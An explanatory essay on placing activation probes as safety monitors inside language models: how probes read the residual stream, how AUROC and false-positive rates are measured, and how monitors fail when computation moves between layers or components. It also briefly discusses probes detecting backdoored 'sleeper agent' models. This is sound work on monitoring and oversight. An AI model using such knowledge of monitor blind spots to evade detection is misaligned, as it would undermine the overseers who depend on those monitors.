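# Where to place monitors inside a language model when the same computation can sit in different components

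## How a transformer processes text and how a probe reads it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Companies that offer such models to the public usually also run safety monitors, which automatically flag problems such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Some monitors are language models that read the conversation. Others use the monitored model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that informed Google's monitoring of its public Gemini models for cyber misuse, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes on the internal activity of its model Claude.

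Developers usually train a probe at one layer of one model, which becomes a problem when the model changes, because the new model may do the same computation somewhere else. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that the components carrying out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. Bakker and Louizos (2026) write in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that, for a new model, developers may need to collect new labelled activations, pick a layer again, and fit and validate another probe.

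### From a sentence to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text, such as "How do I pick the lock on my shed?", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The embedding has 2,048 entries in the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so "lock" has the same embedding whether it means a lock on a shed or a lock on a canal.

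The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.3-70B). A layer here means one transformer block, which has an attention step and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It uses them to take a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, multiplies the result by a matrix, and adds it to the vector at the current position. A head could carry information from "pick" to "lock" this way, which would help distinguish a door lock from a canal lock. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "lock" contains nothing about "my shed", however many layers the model has.

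The MLP step processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically makes it about four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. Barez and colleagues give the usual account, in which attention routes and combines information across the text, while MLPs transform features and often retrieve facts.

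After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at the last position into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Another function converts these numbers into probabilities. The system picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### The residual stream

Each step adds its output to the vector already there and leaves the rest in place. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Written out, the stream leaving layer L is

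h(L) = E + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where E is the embedding at that position and a(k) and m(k) are the contributions of attention and MLP in layer k. Each contribution depends on the sum so far: a(k) on the streams leaving layer k − 1 at this position and earlier ones, and m(k) on the stream at this position after a(k) has joined it. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling that real models also apply.

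Anything a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier signals, probably because space in the stream is scarce, so a signal present after layer 10 may be gone by layer 30. The individual layer outputs also can't be recovered from the stream alone. After layer 5, the stream is the sum of eleven vectors (one embedding, five attention outputs and five MLP outputs), and very different sets of eleven vectors can have the same sum.

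A transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A full model still has this direct path, but its layers take over some of this prediction.

### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector into one number:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns the dot product plus the bias into a score between 0 and 1. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 and the score is about 0.67. The monitor raises a flag when the score passes a threshold.

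To train a probe, the developer runs labeled harmful and harmless texts through the model, stores the activation h for each, and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels. The model's weights don't change. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses a standard method: it fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, chooses the layer using validation data, and scores the probe once on a test set. A simpler method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as w.

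A probe can be trained on little data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, generated their training conversations with GPT-4o and used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

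The resulting w is specific to that model, because the axes of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. After the rotation, the old w would point in the wrong direction. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share axes, even if they have the same width.

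### Where the probe takes its input

A monitor's read-out location is a layer, a component or stream, and a token position. The layer determines how much processing the model has already done. At a given layer, the probe can read the residual stream, which includes everything added so far, or only the output of that layer's attention or MLP. The monitors of Kramár, McKenzie and Llorente-Saguer each read the residual stream at a single layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's production system, also gives a formula for joining the activations of several layers end to end.

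The token position a probe reads limits what information it can use. In the shed example, a probe on "lock" cannot take into account who owns the shed, but a probe on the question mark can if attention has carried that information there. Many monitors instead pool over all positions, by taking an average, a maximum or a weighted average. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes on the last token were consistently bad at recognising high-stakes conversations, probably because the evidence is spread over the whole text.

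Pooling can determine whether a monitor works. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. When they replaced the average with the maximum of a moving average, the probe missed under 2%, but its false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to almost 14%. Pooling also changes what the probe learns. Llorente-Saguer compared probes at the same layer that pooled differently and found their weight vectors about 73° apart. Each probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when used with the other's pooling.

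### How to score a monitor

Researchers usually summarize a probe's quality with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A narrower measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches when the threshold holds the false-positive rate at, say, 1%.

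The two can come apart, even with 4 harmful prompts (H) and 10 benign ones (B):

| | Prompts from highest to lowest score | AUROC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | H H H B B B B B B H B B B B | 34/40 = 0.85 | 3 of 4 |
| Probe 2 | H B B H H H B B B B B B B B | 34/40 = 0.85 | 1 of 4 |

Each probe correctly ranks 34 of the 40 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. A 10% false-positive rate allows one false alarm. Within that limit, Probe 1 catches three harmful prompts, while Probe 2 catches one because two benign prompts score higher than the remaining harmful ones.

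Real monitors can also have a high AUROC but miss most of the cases they are meant to catch at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer tested a 9-billion-parameter text classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data but caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language-model monitor caught 55% at the same rate.

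Low false-positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and 43% recall raises about 10,000 false alarms to find 43 real cases. At a 0.05% false-positive rate, the false alarms drop to about 500. Kramár and colleagues counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's system, which combines probes with text classifiers, flags 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for its predecessor. A looser threshold is acceptable where a flag only triggers a second, more careful check.

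A threshold also has to suit the text the probe will monitor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A developer who looks only at AUROC would miss these problems.

### Why read activations when the text is there

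The main reason to use a probe instead of a text classifier is cost. A text classifier of similar ability to the monitored model could double the cost of running the service. A probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed, so it adds little more than a few multiplications. McKenzie and colleagues put the saving at about a factor of a million compared with language-model monitors of similar accuracy. The two kinds of monitor also work well together, since a probe can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a text classifier.

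The more ambitious reason to use probes is that a model's activations may reveal deception that its outputs hide. Anthropic made this case in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. However, researchers had built the backdoor themselves, and deception that arises by accident may be harder to detect in the activations.

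In more ordinary cases, activations from the original run seem to add little to what a monitor can learn from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. One monitor used the activations from the original run. Others used only the same model's activations on an altered transcript, such as a paraphrase or the same text in another chat format. The monitor with the original activations did best in every setting, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. Its advantage was larger on prompts where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. So far, the small amount of compute that activation monitors need is a better-supported reason to use them than the extra information in the activations,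 at least for behaviour that leaves clues in the text.

Text classifiers are easier than probes to carry over to a new model, because they take words as input, while a probe depends on the internal coordinates of one model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) credits small read-out models with being easy to retrain and to place on top of a changing base model. Retraining a small probe does take little compute, but its size doesn't reduce the work of labelling data, choosing a layer and validating the probe.

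### Present, decodable and used

A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about a property in a form the probe can easily read, but the model may not use that information.

A property is present if some function of the activations, however complicated, recovers it. It is linearly decodable if comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold is enough to recover it. Suppose two entries of h are each 0 or 1, and the property holds when exactly one of them is 1. The property is present, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the two entries separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). A linear probe would fail, but a small nonlinear one would succeed. A property is used if later computation depends on it, which researchers test by changing the activations that encode it and checking whether the output changes.

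Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, measured how far the layer where a property is easiest to decode can be from the layers where the model uses it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the expertise of a conversation partner was most decodable at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for chance, but altering it there had almost no effect on a measurement at the last layer. The same alteration had 86% of its full effect at layer 36, where probes could barely decode the property. The corpus was only 28 synthetic dialogues, and part of the increase in effect may arise because a later change passes through fewer layers before the measurement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer for changing a behaviour can instead be well before the best layer for detecting it.

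The gap also appears within a single layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into features and listed the 100 that a truth probe weighted most and the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Twelve features were on both lists. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models, where some activations changed the model's count of objects although probes found little information about the count in them.

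A monitor needs to detect a signal, not explain it, so decodability is enough when the monitor is trained. But the signal may not survive the model's next round of training. Training is more likely to preserve a signal that later layers depend on, in a form they can use, than one that nothing downstream depends on. A developer cannot determine from a probe's accuracy alone which kind of signal it relies on.

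## What a monitor at a fixed place sees when the computation moves

Two models can give the same answers but perform a particular computation in different layers. A small invented example shows how this affects a probe.

Suppose a monitor should flag the phrases "pipe bomb" and "bath salts" (a street name for a group of stimulant drugs), but not "bath bomb" or "pipe salts". Assume each word is one token and the four phrases are equally common. Let A and A′ be "pipe" and "bath", and let B and B′ be "bomb" and "salts", so that the monitor should flag (A,B) and (A′,B′) but not (A,B′) or (A′,B). Each word appears equally often in harmful and harmless phrases, so neither word alone indicates whether a phrase is harmful.

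The probe reads the residual stream at the second word, where only two entries matter. In those entries, the embedding of "bomb" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "salts" is (−1, 0). When the two words form a harmful pair, the model adds a flag vector u = (0, 1), which later layers could use to refuse the request.

### One flag, two sources

Model E, like some real models, has an n-gram table, a lookup table that supplies a learned vector for a short sequence of tokens. E's table adds u for the two harmful pairs before layer 1, and the model's layers do not change these two entries. Model T has no such table, and an attention head in layer 5 writes u instead.

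| Phrase | Flag? | E after layer 2 | T after layer 2 | Both after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pipe bomb (A,B) | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| bath salts (A′,B′) | yes | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| pipe salts (A,B′) | no | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| bath bomb (A′,B) | no | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In E, a probe with weights w = (0, 1) gives the harmful phrases a score of 1 and the others 0, so its AUROC after layer 2 is 1.0. (The bias and the sigmoid don't affect the ranking.)

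In T, no probe can do this after layer 2. "Pipe bomb" and "bath bomb" have the same activation at the second word, so they get the same score, s. "Bath salts" and "pipe salts" both get a different score, t. Of the four comparisons between a harmful and a harmless phrase, two are ties, which count as half each. Of the other two, one is right if s is higher and the other is right if t is higher, so exactly one is right. The total is 2 out of 4, an AUROC of 0.5. After layer 6, T's activations match E's, and the same probe scores 1.0 in both.

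An earlier head in T might copy the first word's identity to the second position. The information would then be present there but not linearly decodable. A linear probe would still score 0.5 whatever its weights, because its scores for the two harmful inputs would have the same sum as its scores for the two harmless ones.

T's head gets around this by multiplying. An attention head scores each position by taking the dot product of a query computed from the current token and a key computed from the token at that position. Let the query be 1 for "bomb" and −1 for "salts", and the key 1 for "pipe", −1 for "bath" and 0 for the special start token that opens every prompt. If the head multiplies query by key and then by 10, the previous word scores +10 for a harmful pair and −10 otherwise, while the start token always scores 0. The head turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and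 dividing by the total. The previous word therefore gets a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 1), or about 0.99995, for a harmful pair and about 0.00005 otherwise. (This ignores the current token, which can be given a very low score.)

The attention weights depend on both words, but Elhage and colleagues point out that once those weights are set, what a head copies depends only on the token it attends to. "Pipe" and "bath" must therefore both have the value u, and the start token must have the value zero. The head then adds almost exactly u for harmful pairs and almost nothing for other pairs.

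Some attention heads are active on some kinds of input and dormant on others. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to copy the preceding token after certain trigger characters and to predict from the current character otherwise. The attention head attended to the preceding token on triggers and to the start token, which had the smallest value vector, on all other characters. They also found a head in Llama 2-7B that was active on GitHub data and dormant on Wikipedia text.

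Attention to the start token doesn't prove that a head is idle, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention on one token and adds nothing, that token's value in the head must be zero. The paper reports such heads in vision transformers, but also heads whose most-attended token sent a substantial shared vector to every position. Not all models need a token where idle heads can put their attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learned gate on each head's output cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

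### When a later layer erases the flag

A late probe has worked in both models so far, unlike an early one, but it can fail if the MLP in layer 8 of model E erases u. One hidden neuron can do this by reading the second entry and adding its negative, which turns (1, 1) into (1, 0) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves more generally that an MLP step can remove a stored vector of length one by reading it and writing its negative. After layer 8, E's activations match T's after layer 2, so a probe there scores 0.5. E can still refuse the harmful requests if layers 1 to 7 have already used the flag.

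Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured this kind of erasure in a four-layer language model. Six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written. After the third layer's attention step, 12% of the first-layer head's output remained in the stream. When the researchers hid that output from the six heads, 91% of it remained, so the six heads were responding to that output. The study covers one head in one small model.

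Partial erasure only hurts a probe if there is noise. If 9% of u remains and nothing else varies in that direction, the harmful phrases still score highest and the AUROC is still 1.0. With normally distributed noise,

AUROC = Φ(d / (σ√2))

where d is the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, σ is the standard deviation of the noise within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1 and σ = 0.25, the AUROC is 0.998. If a later layer removes 91% of the gap but none of the noise, it falls to 0.60.

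Larger models also lose information about individual tokens as depth increases. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. Information about the current and preceding tokens faded quickly in the early layers at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words split into several tokens, but not at other tokens. They suspect that the models replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression. The probes were linear, so the information may have survived in a form they couldn't detect.

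Some properties stay readable through more layers than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity was easy to decode in early layers and harder in later ones, while its grammatical inflection stayed decodable throughout.

### One component or the whole stream

A monitor could read only the output of T's layer-5 head instead of the residual stream. That would work perfectly in T, where the output is u for harmful pairs and close to zero for harmless ones. In E, the head at the same place has nothing to do with these phrases. If its output is the same for all four phrases, a probe on it scores 0.5, and retraining the probe wouldn't help.

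| Where the probe reads | E | T | E with erasure in layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Output of the layer-5 head | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Stream after layer 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stream after layer 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stream after layer 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The stream after layer 5 is a sum that includes both the embedding and the head's output, so u appears in it whichever of the two supplied it. A probe there can't distinguish the two models, which is an advantage for a monitor. In T the flag is in the stream from layer 5 onwards, and in the erasing version of E it is there up to layer 7, so a probe after layer 5, 6 or 7 works in both. If E erased u in layer 4 instead, no single layer would work for both models.

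The toy example also simplifies the problem by giving E and T the same u. In practice, each model would probably need its own probe, even at layer 5.

Within a single model, reading one component can still work better than reading the residual stream. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compared probes in three models, using questions about chemical harms. Probes on attention or MLP activations beat probes on the residual stream by 7% to 12% on a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. One plausible reason is that a component's output leaves out most of the unrelated material in the stream.

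Other comparisons found a smaller difference or the opposite result. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), harmfulness probes on Llama-3.1-8B had a test accuracy of 0.90 on attention outputs and 0.89 on the residual stream, and 0.65 and 0.60 on unfamiliar data. *HalluTracer* (2026), which predicts whether an answer will be truthful, found a difference of at most 0.005 between a selected head and the stream on two datasets, and the stream did better on a third. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that word identity was much harder to predict from attention outputs in the middle layers, with an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 from the stream.

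These results all compare read-out locations within one model, so they don't measure relocation, which is a difference between two models. A small advantage from reading a head's output today may not matter much if the computation happens elsewhere in the next version. Reading the residual stream avoids this problem only if the computation still finishes at or before the layer the monitor reads.

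### Lost, moved or drifted

Suppose a developer trains a probe on E after layer 2, and the probe is useless on the next version of the model. This could happen for three reasons, each of which calls for a different response.

The new version may no longer distinguish "pipe bomb" from "bath bomb" in any component. If so, no probe on its activations will work, and the developer has to monitor the text some other way.

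The property may have moved away from the chosen layer, as it would if the new version were T. In that case, retraining the probe after layer 2 does not help, but a probe after layer 5 works perfectly. If the property is erased early, a late probe fails in the same way, and the developer would have to move the probe to an earlier layer.

The direction may have changed instead. If the new version still writes a flag before layer 1, but in the third entry of the stream, the old weights (0, 1, 0) will not detect it. A probe retrained at the same layer would learn (0, 0, 1) and score 1.0.

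Drift is usually less extreme than this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across training stages of the Olmo models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. The cosine between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. The later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. In the noisy toy example above, turning u until its cosine with the old probe was 0.72 would reduce the gap d to 0.72 and the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.98. But the example assumes equal noise in every direction. In a real model, the old direction may pick up unrelated content that varies much more, so a developer can't judge from the cosine alone whether a probe still works.

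### Dividing up a drop in AUROC

Five AUROC measurements are enough to estimate how much each kind of failure contributes. Two come from the old model:

- A0 is the probe's AUROC at the chosen layer.
- B0 is the AUROC of a probe at the best layer.

The other three come from the new model:

- F is the AUROC of the frozen probe, meaning the old probe applied unchanged at the chosen layer.
- R is the AUROC of a refitted probe, meaning one trained afresh at that layer.
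- B is the AUROC of a refitted probe at the best layer, which may not be the same layer as before.

The total drop is then

A0 − F = (B0 − B) + [(B − R) − (B0 − A0)] + (R − F)

The equation always holds because the right-hand side simplifies to the left. It is a way of dividing up the change, not an established measure from the research literature. B0 − B is the loss everywhere, which is how much worse the best available probe has become. The term in square brackets is relocation, which is how far the chosen layer now falls short of the best one, minus the shortfall it already had. R − F is drift, the part that retraining at the same layer recovers.

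Here are two invented cases and the change from E to T with a probe after layer 2:

| | A0 | B0 | F | R | B | Total drop | Lost everywhere | Relocation | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.955 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Case 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| E to T | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

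In Case 1, drift accounts for 93% of the drop, and a new probe at the old layer brings the AUROC back to 0.94. In Case 2, the same repair raises the AUROC to only 0.65, while moving the probe to the best layer raises it to 0.95. A developer who measured only F would know that both monitors had deteriorated but not which repair to try.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides some direct evidence on drift. Retraining probes at the same layer in 42 test cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So in the typical case, almost none of the loss came from the signal moving out of that layer or disappearing from the model.

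A change in the best layer is weaker evidence of relocation than it looks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell preferred from rejected answers in Qwen3-4B. The best layer was 24, with an AUROC of 0.938. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the best layer was 20, with an AUROC of 0.908. The loss everywhere is the difference between these two scores, 0.03. The relocation term is 0.908 − R, where R is the new AUROC at layer 24. It would be only 0.008 if R were 0.90, with several layers about equally good, and 0.208 if R were 0.70. After another method, KTO, the best AUROC rose to 0.988, which makes the loss everywhere negative, at −0.05.

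### Where the division can mislead

Picking the best layer on the test data inflates both B and B0. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90 and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 32 measurements will be about 0.94 on average. Errors on the same test prompts tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but not zero. Inflating B makes relocation look larger and loss everywhere look smaller, and inflating B0 does the reverse. The two inflations cancel only if they are equal, which is unlikely if one model has many good layers and the other has few. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this inflation.

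The refitted probes also have to be well trained. If the developer has too few labelled examples from the new model, R will be too low and some of the drift will look like relocation. If B is also too low, the property may seem lost when it isn't. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly argues that researchers who delete a direction from a model's activations should train a new probe on the altered activations before concluding that the information is gone.

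B covers only the places the developer searched. If every probe reads the last token, a signal that has moved to another token will look lost. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how training changes a model's judgement of a text, such as whether a human or an AI wrote it. The study used two models with published checkpoints from each stage of training and swapped internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onwards, swapping the states at positions after the text transferred the change in the models' answers, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. After such an update, a monitor that reads the text could therefore perform differently from one that reads the position where the answer begins.

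Finally, AUROC can't detect drift that shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose the toy monitor flags any score above 0.5, and an update adds 0.6 to the second entry for all four phrases. The scores become 1.6 for the harmful phrases and 0.6 for the harmless ones. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the monitor now flags all four phrases. Shire and Kim (2026) found milder versions of this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, where they kept the probe and its threshold fixed across 16 updates of public models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. All the terms in the equation could be close to zero for such an update, so a developer also needs to check the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

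## The same work done in the embeddings of one model and the attention of another

Toy model E got its flag from an n-gram table, while model T computed the same flag in attention. Real models now differ in this way too. In January 2026, researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released Engram, a module that adds a large n-gram table to a transformer. Cheng, Tian and colleagues argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) that much of any text consists of names and set phrases whose meaning hardly changes, and that an ordinary transformer uses several layers to work out what a table could supply in one step.

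### How Engram's lookup works

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. There are nearly 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many for a table with one row each.

Engram therefore uses hashing, in which a fixed formula turns the tokens' ID numbers into a row number in a table of manageable size. The formula sometimes gives unrelated phrases the same row, so Engram has eight tables with different formulas for each sequence length. Two phrases that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in the others. The module joins the 16 rows it retrieves into one vector, e.

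These rows depend only on the last three tokens. The rest of the text has its influence through a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the retrieved information enters the model. Learned matrices turn e into a key k and a value v, and the gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where h is the residual stream at that position, d is its length, σ is the sigmoid function and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The module adds αv to the stream, plus a small term that mixes in values from three, six and nine tokens earlier. If the retrieved rows don't fit the context, α should be close to zero. "Bath salts" retrieves the same rows in a message about drugs as in one about birthday presents, but the gate can let more through in one than in the other.

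Engram-27B, the main model in the paper, has 30 layers and uses these tables at layers 2 and 15, just before the attention step. The researchers chose an early layer after trying a single table at each layer of a smaller, 12-layer model. Adding a table at layer 2 reduced the smaller model's validation loss (its prediction error on held-out text) from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 was worse because h has not yet been through attention there and gives the gate no context. Later layers were also worse, presumably because the model had already done much of the table's work by then. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

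### What a lookup can replace

Cheng and colleagues illustrate that work with the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". They borrow the example from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had a language model put into words what the vector at "Wales" represented after each layer of an ordinary transformer:

| After layer | What the generated text described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Wales, as a country in the United Kingdom |
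| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

Attention brings in "Princess of" and then "Diana", and it takes about six layers for the model to identify the person.

A table could supply much, but not all, of this at layer 2. Engram-27B looks up at most three tokens at a time, so if each word is one token, it can retrieve a row for "Princess of Wales" but not for the full name. The model still has to connect the title to Diana. Cheng and colleagues found high gate values at the ends of "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

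### Engram-27B against an ordinary model

To measure the effect of the tables, Cheng and colleagues trained a baseline without them, MoE-27B. Both models are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Engram-27B has 55 experts per layer instead of MoE-27B's 72, and the parameters this frees go into its tables, which have 5.7 billion parameters. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

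Engram-27B scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison. Its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The second gain is harder to explain by stored facts alone. The researchers attribute it to the lookups freeing the early layers for other work, and they tested this explanation in two ways.

The first test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. The researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the model's final ones, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The divergence was consistently lower in Engram-27B than in MoE-27B, with the largest gap in the early layers, which means Engram-27B gets close to its final prediction at an earlier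 layer.

The other test compared the layers of the two models directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researchers ran the same texts through both models and kept the activations at the last token of each named entity. For one layer of one model, let X be the matrix with one row of activations per text. Then K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows, which shows which texts the layer represents similarly. L is the same matrix for a layer of the other model. The similarity of the two layers is

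CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the entries of two such matrices vary together. CKA is 1 if both layers have the same pattern of similarities between texts. Rotating either set of activations makes no difference, so CKA can compare models whose axes have nothing in common.

An alignment index then summarizes which baseline layer each Engram layer most resembles. For Engram layer j, the researchers took the five baseline layers with the highest CKA and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity:

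a(j) = Σ S(i, j) · i / Σ S(i, j)

Here S(i, j) is the CKA between baseline layer i and Engram layer j, and both sums run over those five layers. If the five were layers 10 to 14, with similarities of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80, the index would be 12.

Layer 5 of Engram-27B had an index of about 12, and the index was higher than the layer number across a wide range of layers. Averaging five layers distorts the index near the ends of the network. Even if the two models were identical, layer 1 would probably match layers 1 to 5 best and get an index of about 3. But layer 5 would match layers 3 to 7 and get an index of about 5, so the distortion can't explain a value of 12.

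The choice of text is a bigger limitation. A lookup should help most at the last token of a name, so the shift may be much smaller elsewhere. Knowing the index for two baselines trained from different random starting points would also help, since some variation between models is normal.

### What this means for a monitor at a fixed layer

Cheng and colleagues did not test any monitors, so they report no AUROC for a probe in either model. CKA also compares layers as a whole, so two layers can have a high CKA even if a particular property, such as whether a request is harmful, is easy to decode in only one of them. And since CKA ignores rotation, a high value doesn't mean that a probe trained on one layer would work on the other with the same weights.

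Still, the result suggests which model changes are risky for probes. Suppose a probe after layer 5 of Engram-27B flags mentions of certain dangerous chemicals, and the developer's next model has no n-gram tables. If the alignment index is a fair guide, the next model may not have combined the tokens of each chemical's name by layer 5. Refitting the probe at that layer would then recover little, and the developer might have to move it to around layer 12. This shift would add to the usual differences between models in the best layer to probe.

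The opposite change, from MoE-27B to Engram-27B, is safer. The information arrives earlier in Engram-27B, so a probe after layer 12 would probably still find the name of the chemical unless a layer in between has erased it. The developer would need to refit the probe but might not need to move it. However, the probe would miss anything that only the table at layer 15 supplies.

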